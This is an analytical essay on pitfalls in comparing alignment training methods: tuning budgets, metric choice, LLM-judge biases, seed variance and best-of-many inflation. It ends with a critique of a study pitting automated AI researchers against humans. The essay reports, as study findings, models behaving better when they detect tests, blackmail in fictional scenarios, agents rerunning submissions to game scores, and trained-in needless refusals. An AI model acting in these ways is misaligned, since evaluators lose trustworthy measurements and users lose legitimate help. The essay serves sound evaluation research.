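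Giving each method equal computing power for tuning is fairer for someone with a fixed budget, such as a small laboratory. In Li's study at 1.5 billion parameters, a DPO run took about 0.33 GPU-hours and a run of the best GRPO version took 2.8. A budget of 10 GPU-hours would allow 30 DPO runs but only three GRPO runs. This rule would give the wrong answer for a company that wants the best possible model and can tune both methods thoroughly, because the method that needs less computing power per run could win just by getting more attempts.

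A third rule would let each method's own advocates tune it. This would use the inventors' knowledge, and nobody could blame a loss on an outsider's mistake. But advocates differ in skill, time and money, so the comparison could favor the best-staffed team instead of the best method. An old baseline may have no advocates left. Advocates would also need a common compute limit and a final test that none of them had seen. Spangher and colleagues used a simpler version, in which they asked inventors which settings to try and then ran the search themselves.

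A comparison meant for small teams should give each method equal computing power, while one meant to find the best method for a flagship model should come closer to a contest in which each method is tuned by its own advocates. For either purpose, a curve showing each method's best score after one, three, ten and thirty tuning attempts would be more useful than a single number. If the new method leads along the whole curve, weak tuning of the baseline is unlikely to explain its win. If the baseline catches up by the tenth attempt, the new method is easier to tune but probably no better once both are well tuned.

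## How the choice of metric can decide the winner

Even if a developer tunes both methods equally well, the winner can depend on the choice of metric. The developer may measure several outcomes and decide which to emphasise after seeing the results. A metric may also favour one method for reasons unrelated to quality, such as the length of its answers. Even an unbiased metric may reveal little about the behaviour people care about. Naming the main metric in advance stops the developer from picking a favourable one afterwards, but it doesn't fix a biased or irrelevant metric.

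### Choosing a metric after seeing the results

Trying many metrics raises the chance of a false alarm, just as testing many DPO variants does. If a developer compares two equally good methods on ten independent metrics, the chance that at least one difference looks significant at the 5% level is

$$1 - 0.95^{10} \approx 0.40$$

Suppose a developer compares two equally good methods on ten independent metrics and tests each difference at the 5% level. The chance of at least one false positive is about 40%, and the chance of at least one that favours the new method is about 22%. Real metrics usually overlap, which lowers both figures. But a developer can mislead readers even without a significant result. If each measured difference has a standard error of about 2 points, the new method will lead by about 3 points on average on its most favourable metric.

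Nießl, Herrmann and colleagues (2021), in *Over-optimism in benchmark studies and the multiplicity of design and analysis options*, measured how much such choices can change a real ranking. They analysed the results of a neutral comparison of 13 methods for predicting cancer patients' survival, using every combination of the options below.

| Choice | Options |
|---|---|
| Data sets | 9: all 18, or one of eight subsets of 8 to 10, chosen by features such as the number of patients |
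| Metric | 2: one scores only whether patients are in the right order of risk, the other also scores the predicted probabilities |
| Failed runs | 4 ways of filling in the missing scores |
| Overall ranking | 4 ways of combining scores, such as the mean, the median or the number of data sets won |

This gave 288 rankings. Eight of the 13 methods came first in at least one of them, and four more came second. The remaining method, a reference that ignores all information about the individual patient, still reached third place. Ten methods came last or tied for last in some ranking.

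A researcher is unlikely to try all 288 combinations, so Nießl and colleagues also simulated one who gradually adjusts the comparison to suit a favourite method. For each method, they went through the four choices in turn and kept whichever option helped it most. Eight methods reached their best possible rank this way, and 11 of the 13 needed no more than two changes. The metric and the data sets made the most difference, and a researcher could have defended either metric.

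Chance explains part of this movement, because most of the data-set options used only about half the data. Some methods did well under most options. One that used only patients' clinical information came first or second in about half the rankings. A method with that record is a safer choice than one that wins only under its inventor's preferred analysis.

### Longer answers and tidier formatting

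AlpacaEval, a widely used test of chat models, favors long answers. An LLM judge, GPT-4 Turbo, compares a model's answers to 805 instructions with its own. In *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) tested GPT-4 Turbo against its own standard answers. It won 22.9% of comparisons when told to be concise and 64.3% when asked for as much detail as possible. A training method could therefore raise a model's score a great deal just by making its answers longer.

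Dubois and colleagues correct for this with a regression, which estimates the chance that the judge prefers a model's answer:

$$P(\text{win}) = \sigma\big(q + \phi \tanh(\Delta/s) + d\big)$$

- $q$ is the model's general quality compared with its opponent's.
- $\Delta$ is the difference in length between the two answers, and $s$ is the standard deviation of that difference.
- $\phi$ is the estimated effect of length. The function $\tanh$ levels off, so a huge difference in length counts for little more than a large one.
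- $d$ allows for instructions that are unusually hard or easy for the model.
- $\sigma$ is the logistic function, as in DPO's loss.

They then set $\Delta$ to zero and average over all the instructions, which estimates the win rate if both answers had been the same length. With this correction, GPT-4 Turbo's win rate varied only from 41.9% to 51.6%. AlpacaEval's ranking of models also correlated more closely with that of Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote on anonymous models' answers (0.98, up from 0.94).

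AlpacaEval's length correction can fail. *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (2024) points out that the correction needs both long and short answers from every model. If a method makes nearly all answers long, the regression can't reliably separate length from quality, and AlpacaEval doesn't check for this.

Judges also differ in their preferences. *Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) tested five judges on pairs of answers in which one was a padded version of the other. On a scale from −1 (always prefers the shorter answer) to 1 (always prefers the longer), Llama 3.3 scored 0.44 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 0.40, while GPT-4o scored −0.04 and Claude Sonnet 4 scored −0.12. Formatting had a larger effect. When content was identical, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 strongly preferred answers in markdown, the code for headings and bullet points, with scores of 0.76 and 0.68.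 GPT-4o scored 0.10.

In a small check, two people chose the markdown version 57% of the time, while four of the five judges chose it in 73% to 97% of the same pairs. Soumik used only about 50 pairs for each test of length, so the exact scores are uncertain. But the differences are large enough that a developer whose method produces bullet points could gain several points by choosing a judge that favors them.

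### Judges that favour their own family

An LLM judge may give its own answers high scores because it is biased or because the answers are good. Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025), in *Play Favorites*, separated the two by collecting human scores as well. Nine models each answered 596 prompts, which gave 5,364 answers. Trained human raters scored them all, and so did the nine models. The team then fitted a regression that can be summarised as:

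**judge's score = leniency + sensitivity × human score + self-bias + family bias**

Leniency accounts for judges that give higher scores than people do, and sensitivity accounts for judges whose scores respond less to quality. Self-bias is the extra credit a judge gives its own answers, and family bias is the extra credit it gives to answers from related models.

GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet both favoured their own answers, and the GPT and Claude judges also favoured other models from their own families. The Llama and Mistral judges showed no family bias, and Llama 3 8B marked its own answers down. The self-bias of GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet was small, but it was about as large as the gap between the two models' scores (0.02 on a scale where most averages lay between 0.90 and 1), so it could decide which of them came first. Controlling for length barely changed the estimates. The main weakness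 is that the human scores were noisy, so some of the apparent bias could reflect real quality that the raters missed.

In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model family's answers received more support from the judge in that family than from the other judges. Their main estimate needed no human scores. The advantage averaged 6.7 percentage points and ranged from 3.4 to 8.4 across four families. That average is larger than eight of the nine gaps between neighbouring models in an AlpacaEval top ten.

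The study also shows how easily researchers can mismeasure a judge's bias toward its own model family. A simpler calculation compares the support a judge gives its own family with the support it gives the others. By that measure, the Qwen judge had a bias of 16 points and the Yi judge had none, mainly because Qwen's answers were better. With answer quality held fixed, both judges had a bias of 7.6 points.

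*Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues, 2026) argues that researchers have greatly overstated self-preference, the tendency of LLM judges to favor their own answers. A judge that can't solve a problem may vote almost at random, and so often choose its own wrong answer. The team compared how often judges voted for their own wrong answers with how often they voted for equally wrong answers from other models. On average, this near-random voting accounted for 89.6% of the self-preference that earlier methods had measured, and about half of the earlier findings were no longer statistically significant.

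This is a serious objection to simple counts of how often a judge chooses its own answers. It is less damaging to Awuni and colleagues' result, because their judges never graded their own answers and all graded the same pairs. Family bias seems to be real but modest, and large figures that don't control for quality warrant caution.

If a developer applies both training methods to the same Qwen model, there is no obvious reason for a Qwen judge to favour either one. But the judge may still be biased if the methods use different training data. *Preference Leakage* (2025) reports that judges favour models trained on data generated by the judge itself or by a related model. A method that trains on GPT-4's answers might therefore beat one that trains on human answers simply because GPT-4 is the judge.

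Hiding the models' names doesn't stop a judge model from favoring its own answers. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a study of medical questions, every judge ranked its own answer higher than outside judges did. Revealing who wrote each answer reduced the bias by only about 8%. A developer would do better to use a judge unrelated to either method's training data and to check a sample of its verdicts against people's.

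### A 12% gain in context

The results in *ξ-DPO* (Fan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) show how much the presentation of a metric can matter. ξ-DPO is a variant of SimPO that replaces SimPO's two main settings with one that is meant to be easier to choose. The paper's text highlights a 12.0% relative improvement in win rate over AlphaDPO, another variant, on a Mistral model. The table below gives both methods' scores on AlpacaEval 2 for all four combinations of model and data.

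| Starting model | Win rate: AlphaDPO | Win rate: ξ-DPO | Length-corrected: AlphaDPO | Length-corrected: ξ-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 32.6% | 36.5% | 32.3% | 33.2% |
| Llama 3 8B | 38.1% | 39.1% | 46.6% | 47.1% |
| Llama 3 8B, other data | 51.1% | 50.5% | 58.7% | 57.5% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 66.1% | 67.5% | 73.4% | 75.4% |

The 12.0% is the relative increase from 32.6% to 36.5%, a difference of 3.9 percentage points. This is the largest of the eight differences in the table, and it falls to 0.9 points after length correction. Averaged over all four rows, ξ-DPO's lead is 1.4 points before correction and about half a point after it. It would be equally accurate to summarize ξ-DPO as half a point better on average and worse in one case out of four.

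Fan and colleagues published the whole table and acknowledged the loss. Their method, ξ-DPO, also has a more consistent lead over SimPO, of 1.9 to 3.3 points after correction. But on writing database queries, a task where a program can check the answers, ξ-DPO scored 69.0% and SimPO 68.7%. On MT-Bench, where GPT-4 gives marks out of ten, their scores were equal or within 0.2 in the three cases with results for both.

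In the same results, the choice of metric also decides the winner in some cases. By raw win rate, DPO beat SimPO in three of the four cases, by 0.1 to 1.9 points. After length correction, SimPO won all three by 2.0 to 3.7 points. A developer could therefore use a respectable metric to support either method.

The same absolute gain looks larger in relative terms when the starting figure is low. The 3.9-point gain on Mistral would have been a relative gain of only 6% on Gemma. For harmful behaviour, though, the relative figure can be more useful. Cutting the rate of a serious failure from 2% to 1% halves the number of people harmed, but describing the change as "98% safe to 99% safe" makes it look trivial. Readers need both absolute rates so they can calculate the absolute and relative changes themselves.

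### Safety scores as surrogate outcomes

A safety score is a surrogate outcome, like cholesterol in the statin trials. A method can improve the score without improving how a model behaves with real users.

**Needless refusals.** A model that refuses every request will get a perfect score on a test that counts only harmful answers. *Safety for Whom?* (2026) describes a less extreme case, in which researchers trained Qwen3-8B to refuse harmful political requests. The model's rate of unsafe answers on a wider range of topics fell from 26% to 0.1%, but its rate of needless refusals rose from 2% to 74% on XSTest, which includes harmless questions that sound dangerous.

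Safety training doesn't have to cause so many needless refusals. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) found almost no correlation (−0.03) between needless refusals and harmful answers across 21 models. Needless refusal rates ranged from 0.26% to 40.7%, and several models rarely gave harmful answers. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) used a wider set of tests on 53 models and found a strong trade-off between avoiding harmful answers and avoiding needless refusals. The findings differ on how common the trade-off is, but in either case a refusal rate alone can't show whether a method has avoided it.

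The formula behind a score can also reward excessive caution. R-Judge asks a model to read records of AI agents at work and label each one safe or unsafe. Its headline score, F1, combines the share of unsafe records that the model catches with the share of its "unsafe" labels that are correct. About 52.7% of the records are unsafe, so a program that always answers "unsafe" gets

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times 1 \times 0.527}{1 + 0.527} \approx 0.69$$

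Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) found in *Safety, or Just Capability?* that this useless program beat five of 21 real models. OpenAI's o3-mini correctly recognised 97% of the safe records but scored only 0.702. A training method that made a model flag everything as unsafe could look like progress on this test.

**General capability.** In 2024, *Safetywashing* reported that many safety benchmarks correlate strongly with general capability, so developers could present a more capable model as a safer one. More recent work on BBQ, a test of social bias, shows how this happens. BBQ includes questions like this: Maria and John often go to the gym together, so who is strong? The right answer is that nobody can tell. A model may say "John" because it is biased or because it reasons badly. Desai and colleagues found that BBQ accuracy correlates more strongly with reasoning tests than with other bias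 tests, although it is often the only bias result companies report for new models.

The relationship between capability and safety scores varies from test to test, and on some tests more capable models score worse. In Wang and colleagues' original group of 21 models, more capable models were more likely to blackmail people or leak information in fictional scenarios, though the link was much weaker in a larger group. Weak models can also look safe because they are incompetent. AgentHarm, a test of whether agents carry out harmful tasks, counts a failed attempt as safe. Llama 3.1 8B, one of the least capable of the 18 models compared, had the best AgentHarm score.

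Applying each method to the same starting model avoids much of this problem, but training can still make a model better or worse at reasoning. A developer can check for this by reporting a capability score alongside the safety score. If both rise, the safety improvement may still be real, but the new method may be no better for safety than other ways of making a model more capable.

A model may behave better when it can tell it is being tested. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (Nayan, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) found that 24 of 37 open models could distinguish tests from real use better than chance. Firm refusals of harmful requests fell by 5.8 percentage points when the researchers presented the requests as hypothetical. That wording may change how harmful a request seems as well as whether it looks like a test, so the drop is only suggestive evidence about behaviour in real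 use.

Recognition of tests could decide a comparison between two equally good methods. Say that both produce models that misbehave in 2% of cases when they suspect a test and in 20% when they don't. If the new method's model suspects a test 80% of the time and the baseline's model 30%, their measured rates will be

$$0.8 \times 2\% + 0.2 \times 20\% = 5.6\% \qquad \text{and} \qquad 0.3 \times 2\% + 0.7 \times 20\% = 14.6\%$$

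The new method leads by 9 points on the test, but in real use both models will misbehave 20% of the time if neither suspects it is being tested. Training on scenarios close to the test could produce this difference.

More realistic tests help only partly. In *Investigating models for misalignment*, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested three Claude models in a simulation of work inside an AI company. The models could not reliably distinguish real tasks from simulated copies of them. But when asked, they could still tell alignment tests from ordinary work, evidently because of what the tests asked them to do. They committed no sabotage, though AISI notes that a sophisticated model might attempt it only when confident of success. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) cites a case in which an outside evaluator declined to give an alignment assessment because the model so often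 said that it was being tested.

A developer comparing two methods should therefore report how often each model mentions being tested. This won't catch a model that suspects a test without saying so, but a large gap between the methods would be a clear warning.

### Whether developers can do better

A developer can reply that there is no agreed measure of alignment, so any choice of metric will draw complaints. It can add that its own tests check for failures it has seen, while a standard benchmark may cover problems its models don't have.

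There is good evidence that no agreed measure exists. Desai and colleagues ran 56 benchmarks and found that those meant to measure the same aspect of safety, such as refusal or bias, often ranked models very differently. Whether two benchmarks were both scored by an LLM judge predicted their agreement better than whether they covered the same subject. The researchers caution that the benchmarks may not be flawed, since what counts as safe can depend on the user, the task and the values people apply. Requiring every developer to use the same test would hide this disagreement without resolving it.

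In-house tests have also been useful. A benchmark of harmful requests might not have revealed any of the problems that led OpenAI to cancel GPT-6.1 Astra's release.

But the lack of an agreed measure makes selective reporting more dangerous. The 40% chance of a false alarm assumed ten independent metrics. That would be unrealistic for ten mathematics tests, because their results tend to move together. Safety tests often correlate so weakly that the assumption is much closer to the truth. A developer with ten defensible safety tests is therefore more likely to find a win by chance than one with ten mathematics tests.

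A developer can keep its in-house test and still give readers reasons to trust it. The developer can explain which failure the test represents, publish results on every other safety test it ran, and include at least one test that would expose the opposite fault, such as needless refusal. It can also check whether better scores predict better behaviour elsewhere. Wang and colleagues did this for AgentHarm and found a correlation of 0.72 with resistance to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round a model's safeguards. The 95% interval was wide, from 0.17 to 0.97. Both tests measure compliance with harmful requests, so the correlation is weak evidence about other kinds of safety.

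AI companies could run a much better check, because they have records of how people use their models. A company could test whether, among its last ten releases, those with better scores before release had fewer confirmed failures per million conversations afterwards. This would work for common faults such as needless refusals or false claims to have finished a task, but not for sabotage or blackmail, where there would be too few confirmed cases to compare releases.

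## Missing variance and picking the best of many runs

A new method can also beat a well-tuned baseline on a sensible metric by luck. Suppose a developer trains one model with each method, and the new one scores 3 points higher. That lead means little unless readers know how much the scores would vary if the developer repeated the experiment. Papers often omit this because each repeat takes as much compute as the original run. *Unifying Local Communications and Local Updates for LLM Pretraining* (2026) reports single runs and calls this common practice in pretraining. Alignment training usually takes far less compute, so developers have a weaker reason to skip repeats there.

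Luck matters even more when a developer tries many versions of a method and publishes the best one.

### Prompts, answers and seeds

Chance affects a test score in three ways. The test contains a few hundred of the many prompts its makers could have written, and a different selection would give a different score. The model picks its words partly at random, so it may refuse a request on one attempt and comply on the next. The training seed affects the model itself, for example by changing the order of the training examples.

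Developers often try to remove randomness from answers by setting the temperature to zero, which makes the model always choose the most likely next word. This only partly works. Xu, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Phantom Gains*, gave a model the same 200 mathematics problems twice at temperature zero. When the server handled 64 requests at once, 16 of the 200 answers changed from right to wrong or from wrong to right. When it handled them one at a time, 4 still changed.

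A simple formula covers both the choice of prompts and the randomness of answers. If a model gives one answer to each of $n$ prompts, and a share $p$ of those answers are harmful, the standard error of that share (its typical distance from the true rate) is

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

With 440 prompts and a rate of 75%, this gives

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.75 \times 0.25}{440}} \approx 0.021$$

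or about 2.1 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval extends about twice as far in each direction, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 71% to 79%. Halving the interval would take four times as many prompts.

Asking for several answers to each prompt helps less. If a model always complies with half of the 440 requests and complies with the other half on 50% of attempts, its overall rate is again 75%. Ten answers per prompt would cut the standard error from 2.1 points to 1.3, but no number of answers could bring it below 1.2, because the developer would still be using the same 440 prompts.

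Testing both methods on the same prompts makes a comparison more precise with little extra effort, because an unusually hard prompt then affects both scores. Suppose two models differ on only 40 of the 440 prompts, with the new method doing better on 25 and worse on 15. The new method leads by 2.3 percentage points, with a standard error of about 1.4. If the developer had used a separate set of prompts for each model, the standard error would have been about 2.9.

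None of these calculations accounts for variation between training seeds. Testing one model on a million prompts would measure that model very precisely, but it wouldn't show how much the results would change if the same training were repeated with a different seed. A paper's error bars may therefore leave out the largest source of random variation, so readers should check what they cover.

### How far scores move between seeds

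Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, measured how the seed affects the results of a safety test. They trained two small open models, Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral-7B, on collections of harmless questions and answers. They repeated each training run with five seeds and saved a copy of the model after each of five passes through the data. Together with a further experiment, this gave them 150 versions. They gave each version 440 unsafe requests and recorded the share it fulfilled.

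In the most extreme case, two Llama models trained on the same data with the same settings but different seeds fulfilled 73% and 82% of the requests. A developer who compared two equally safe methods by training one model with each could therefore have reported a 9-point safety gain.

Both the seed and the models' random word choice contributed to that gap, but random word choice alone would usually spread five such scores over less than 5 points. The 9-point gap is also the largest of many that the team examined, so a typical gap would be smaller.

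Training on either dataset made the models substantially more harmful, whatever the seed. Raising the temperature had a smaller effect on the Llama models. They gave more harmful answers on average, but the results for different seeds overlapped so much that a researcher with only one model could have concluded the opposite.

*Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) used a test of 1,000 questions, which implies an error of ±3.4 points from the choice of questions. The variation between training runs was roughly twice as large. The researchers had been treating every drop in the score as the effect of a change in the training, and had never checked whether the original training would give the same score twice.

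Other training is much more stable. *Correctness vs Efficiency* (2026) describes reinforcement learning for writing code, repeated with three seeds. The standard deviation between seeds was at most 0.5 points for models with 32 billion parameters and about 0.7 to 1.0 points for models with 7 billion. The methods also kept the same order at the smaller size. The spread still depended on the metric. In the larger models, the rates of particular kinds of failure had standard deviations of up to 3.3 points. A developer therefore can't safely use a figure for seed variation from another paper, or even from another metric in the same paper.

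*Phantom Gains*, by Xu and colleagues, reports a comparison that reversed when they added seeds. They tested two ways for a model to learn from its own answers. STaR keeps answers that match the known solution, and the other method keeps answers that agree with the majority of the model's attempts. They counted how many problems each model lost the ability to solve for each one it learned to solve, so lower is better.

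| Seed | STaR | Majority vote |
|---|---|---|
| First | 0.70 | 0.55 |
| Second | 0.74 | 1.53 |
| Third | 0.45 | 1.33 |

Majority voting looks better with the first seed alone but much worse with the other two, where the model lost more than it learned. The team recommends at least three seeds but warns that three are too few to establish which method is better.

The same researchers initially thought that self-training had made a model 10 points less likely to refuse harmful requests. Their test had only ten prompts, and the drop disappeared when they used 50. With ten prompts and one answer to each, a single changed answer moves the score by 10 points.

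### How many seeds a comparison needs

The number of seeds depends on two quantities: $\sigma$, the standard deviation between seeds, and $\delta$, the true difference between the methods. For an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% level, each method needs about

$$n \approx 16\left(\frac{\sigma}{\delta}\right)^2$$

training runs. Bao and Bindschaedler (2025), in *Towards Reliable and Generalizable Differentially Private Machine Learning*, recommend a version of this rule for research on privacy-protecting training, where results vary a great deal between runs. The 16 comes from the standard error of a difference between two averages, which is $\sigma\sqrt{2/n}$. The true difference has to be about 2.8 times as large as this to have an 80% chance of showing up, and $2 \times 2.8^2$ is about 16.

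If the standard deviation between seeds is 2 points, detecting a true difference of 4 points requires four seeds per method. Detecting a difference of 2 points requires 16, and 1 point requires 64. The rule behind these figures slightly underestimates the number of seeds needed when its result is very small.

Large leads therefore take few seeds to confirm, and very few would be enough for the 43-point lead in *Model Spec Midtraining*. Li and colleagues used four, which would be enough to reliably detect the 7-point lead on their other model only if the standard deviation between seeds was at most about 3.5 points. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to reinforcement learning for language models, similarly accepts a single seed for results such as how much faster a program runs, because repeating the measurement can show how uncertain it is, but not for a 2-point gain in accuracy.

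The standard deviation between seeds is hard to know in advance. Xiaoyi Li trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model with DPO on three seeds and found a standard deviation of 0.61 points. In Li's separate comparison of 20 variants, five DPO runs at the same size had a standard deviation of 2.27 points. Detecting a 1-point difference would take about 6 seeds per method if the true value were 0.61, and about 82 if it were 2.27. This disagreement is not surprising, because the 95% interval for a standard deviation estimated from three runs extends from about half the measured value to more than six times it.

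### Seeds that did nothing

Xiaoyi Li also found that many of the study's seeds had no effect. The software that shuffled the training examples used seed 0 by default, and Li's code never passed it the chosen seed. Every run started from the same pretrained model, so nothing else varied, and runs with different seeds were identical to the last byte. DPO at 1.5 billion parameters scored exactly 51.18% with each of three seeds.

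After Li fixed the fault, three DPO runs averaged 49.08%. The software's default order of examples had apparently happened to favor DPO. Without the fix, the reported average would have been 2 points too high and the standard deviation would have been zero, making DPO look perfectly stable.

Li repeated the main comparisons at 1.5 billion parameters and some at 3 billion, but none at 7 billion, where several methods still have a reported spread of zero. SimPO's rise to first place at 7 billion is therefore based on effectively one run of each method, and it led DPO by only 2 points. At 3 billion, two runs of DPO with different seeds scored 12.4% and 16.5%. Another method, KTO, scored 15.3%, so whether DPO beat it could depend on the seed alone.

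In the comparison of 20 variants, Li reports that for 12 of them, all five seeds ended training with exactly the same loss, yet every variant's scores differ between seeds. These results are hard to reconcile if the test was deterministic.

The shuffling software is widely available, so other teams may have ineffective seeds without knowing. They can check by training briefly with two seeds and confirming that the losses differ.

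Nobody seems to have counted how many recent alignment papers report variation between training runs. The nearest thing is an older survey of language processing research, *We need to talk about random seeds* (Bethard, 2022). It covered 85 articles from 2015 to 2021 that mentioned a random seed, and Bethard judged that 48 of them used seeds in a risky way. Half of those 48 used a single fixed seed. The other half compared methods by varying only the seed, which Bethard considers risky because the best version of each method may also need different settings. The survey excluded articles that never mentioned a seed, which Bethard thinks probably used just one.

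### Why the best of many results is too good

Suppose a developer tests 150 versions of a method that are all equally good, and each score has a standard error of 3 points. Any one score has about a 0.5% chance of being at least 2.6 standard errors too high, but there is about a 50% chance that at least one of the 150 will be. On average, the best score will be about 2.6 standard errors too high, or nearly 8 points.

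| Number of equally good versions | Average inflation of the best score, in standard errors | Inflation with a standard error of 3 points |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 1.2 | 3.5 |
| 10 | 1.5 | 4.6 |
| 50 | 2.2 | 6.7 |
| 150 | 2.6 | 7.9 |

More than half of the inflation from 150 versions already appears with ten, so a developer doesn't need a huge search to mislead readers.

The inflation is smaller when the versions differ in quality, because the winner is then more likely to be a good version than a lucky one. If the true scores of the 150 versions have a standard deviation of 9 points, and each measurement still has a standard error of 3, the best score is only about 2.5 points too high.

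Choosing among seeds works the same way. *Which Leakage Types Matter?* (2026) measured the effect for ordinary prediction programs on 2,047 datasets. On a scale from 0.5 (guessing) to 1, reporting the best of ten seeds raised the score by 0.016 on average, and reporting the best of 100 raised it by 0.026. The effect was smaller on larger datasets and had almost vanished at 5,000 examples.

A bigger test would not fully solve the problem, because alignment training with different seeds can produce models that really behave differently. A company may reasonably train ten models and release the safest. The chosen model's advantage is then partly real, but the training method does not reliably produce it, so someone else who uses the method will usually get an average result.

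Bao and Bindschaedler call the deliberate choice of favourable seeds "seed hacking". To measure how much it could change results, they trained the same image classifier with 500 seeds. The best and worst results were 3.61 points apart with ordinary training and as much as 5.57 points apart with training that adds noise to protect privacy. They then retested 11 privacy methods whose inventors had claimed record results. They reproduced every original result, but only seven methods fully delivered the claimed improvement on other data or models. Weaknesses in the work behind the other four included reporting results from a single run.

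Picking the best result is still a sensible way to find a good method. *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (2026) tested eight rules for deciding when an AI agent should replace itself with a modified version, repeatedly using the same benchmark. Taking the version with the best score led to a true improvement of 7.04 points on average over 30 runs, compared with only 2.35 for a strict statistical correction that accepted very few changes. But taking the best score also led to many replacements that were not real improvements, including 6 of the 35 in three of the runs.

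A developer can therefore search as widely as it likes, provided it doesn't use the winning score to estimate how good the method is. It should retrain the winner with new seeds, test it on new prompts, and publish the new score, which will usually be lower.

### Automated researchers against 28 human researchers

In August 2026 Anthropic published a comparison in which nearly all of these problems matter. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner asked AI agents to invent alignment training methods. The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8, so the study is also evidence about how capable an Anthropic product is.

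The agents worked on ten faults, such as deception and sycophancy (agreeing with users who are wrong), each in a small open model. For each fault, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read the literature, proposed a method, trained the model for about half an hour, saw its scores and tried again. Most faults received 150 to 220 attempts.

For comparison, 28 people with experience in AI safety research submitted 30 ideas covering seven of the faults. They had up to eight hours for each idea. The study's team then carried out every idea and trained the model with three seeds.

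Anthropic reports in its public summary that the automated researchers closed 85% of the "safety gap" on deception, while the human researchers closed 20%. The safety gap is the difference between the untrained model's score and a perfect score.

The 85% averages the best result from each of several automated searches, while the 20% averages all six human ideas, including the failures. Averaging over several searches makes the 85% more stable, but luck still inflates it because each search contributes only its best result.

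Comparing the best automated method with the best human idea gives a much smaller lead. In the charts from Chen and colleagues, the best human idea for deception closed 68% of the gap, and the best method from the main automated search closed 82%. The public summary also mentions that Claude's best method was 20% better than the best human proposal, which matches the ratio of 82 to 68. The lead on deception is therefore either 65 points or 14, depending on which part of the summary you read.

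The scoring formula also pulled down the human average. For each benchmark, the team calculated the share of the gap that a method closed:

$$c = \frac{\text{score after training} - \text{score before}}{1 - \text{score before}}$$

It then combined the benchmarks for a fault with a geometric mean. For three benchmarks this is

$$\text{overall score} = \sqrt[3]{c_1 \times c_2 \times c_3}$$

and it counts as zero if any benchmark fails to improve. A method that closes 20% of the gap on all three benchmarks scores 20%. A method that closes 80% on two of them and makes the last one very slightly worse scores zero. Ideas that significantly damaged the model's general abilities also scored zero.

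This formula stops an agent from improving one benchmark and neglecting the rest, but it puts people who can't see their results at a serious disadvantage. An agent that scored zero could find out which benchmark was responsible and fix the problem on the next attempt. The human researchers had to submit their ideas without testing them. Six ideas would produce the 20% average if two scored 68% and 51%, the two human scores marked on the chart, and the other four scored zero.

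The table compares the best results on all seven faults. The human scores don't account for the check on general abilities, which the only idea for power seeking seems to have failed.

| Fault | Human ideas | Best human idea | Best automated method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deception | 6 | 68% | 82% |
| Jailbreaks | 7 | 10% | 67% |
| Sycophancy | 4 | 12% | 26% |
| Prompt injection | 3 | 15% | 79% |
| Power seeking | 1 | 23% | 41% |
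| Reward hacking | 5 | 0% | 96% |
| Social bias | 4 | 0% | 60% |

Chen and colleagues acknowledge that taking the best of roughly 150 noisy scores biases the automated result upwards. The bias can be estimated from the size of their benchmarks, which averaged about 200 questions each. A method that raises three such benchmarks from 50% to 90% closes 80% of the gap, and its overall score has a standard error of about 2.5 points. The luckiest of 150 attempts would then gain at most 6 or 7 points on average from the choice of questions and the randomness of answers. Variation between seeds could add to this, because each automated attempt counted a single trained model, while the human ideas had three seeds each.

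Luck could therefore explain much of the 14-point leads on deception and sycophancy, but not the leads of more than 50 points on jailbreaks, prompt injection, reward hacking and social bias. On the benchmarks used for those four faults, the automated methods were clearly better than the submitted ideas.

A monitor flagged cheating attempts in 39 of 1,601 agent transcripts. In 26 of those, the agent had resubmitted the same model in the hope of a better score, which one agent described as "just a lottery on a fixed-quality model". One such rerun reached the top three for its fault, but none of the methods that the study reports came from a cheating attempt. The monitor was itself a Claude model and may have missed some cases. Agents can also benefit from luck without cheating, since an agent that tries 20 slightly different versions of a method gets 20 chances at a lucky score.

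The agents' largest advantage was feedback. On deception, the five agents needed 9.7 hours each, or nearly 50 hours combined, to beat the best human idea. The human researchers never learned how their ideas had scored, and some might have done much better after seeing even one result. For this reason, Chen and colleagues say they don't treat the study as a direct comparison, and the public summary repeats the point. An agent still cost only about $4 an hour, not counting the computing power for training, compared with $150 for a human researcher.

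### What the held-out tests add

The study has better evidence that the automated methods improve on no training at all. For each fault, the team held out one benchmark that the agents never saw. The top method from the search beat the untrained model on this benchmark for all ten faults. If the methods had no effect, the chance of ten wins out of ten would be about 0.1%. However, some of the held-out tests were closely related to the ones the agents had worked on. The test for power seeking, for example, used other games from the same benchmark.

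The team then used held-out scores to choose one of the leading methods for each fault, and tested it with Petri, an automated auditing program that holds conversations with a model. Chen and colleagues point out that the held-out test had already been used in selecting the method, so Petri is the cleaner test. The chosen methods made the models safer in almost every case.

Neither test settles how the agents compare with the human researchers, because the reported comparison uses only the benchmarks that the agents had been trying to improve. A further experiment suggests that this limitation matters. The team tested four deception methods from different parts of the automated ranking with Petri, which scores behaviour from 1 to 10, where lower is safer. The untrained model scored 7.5, a method from the middle of the ranking 5.4, and the winner 5.7. On prompt injection, the middle method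 scored 2.5 and the winner 2.1.

The top-ranked methods therefore showed little or no measurable improvement over the mid-ranked ones in these conversations. The team tested only four methods for each of two faults and presents this as an open question. But if the pattern is real, a human idea that closed 68% of the gap on deception might do as well when tested with Petri as an automated method that closed 82%.

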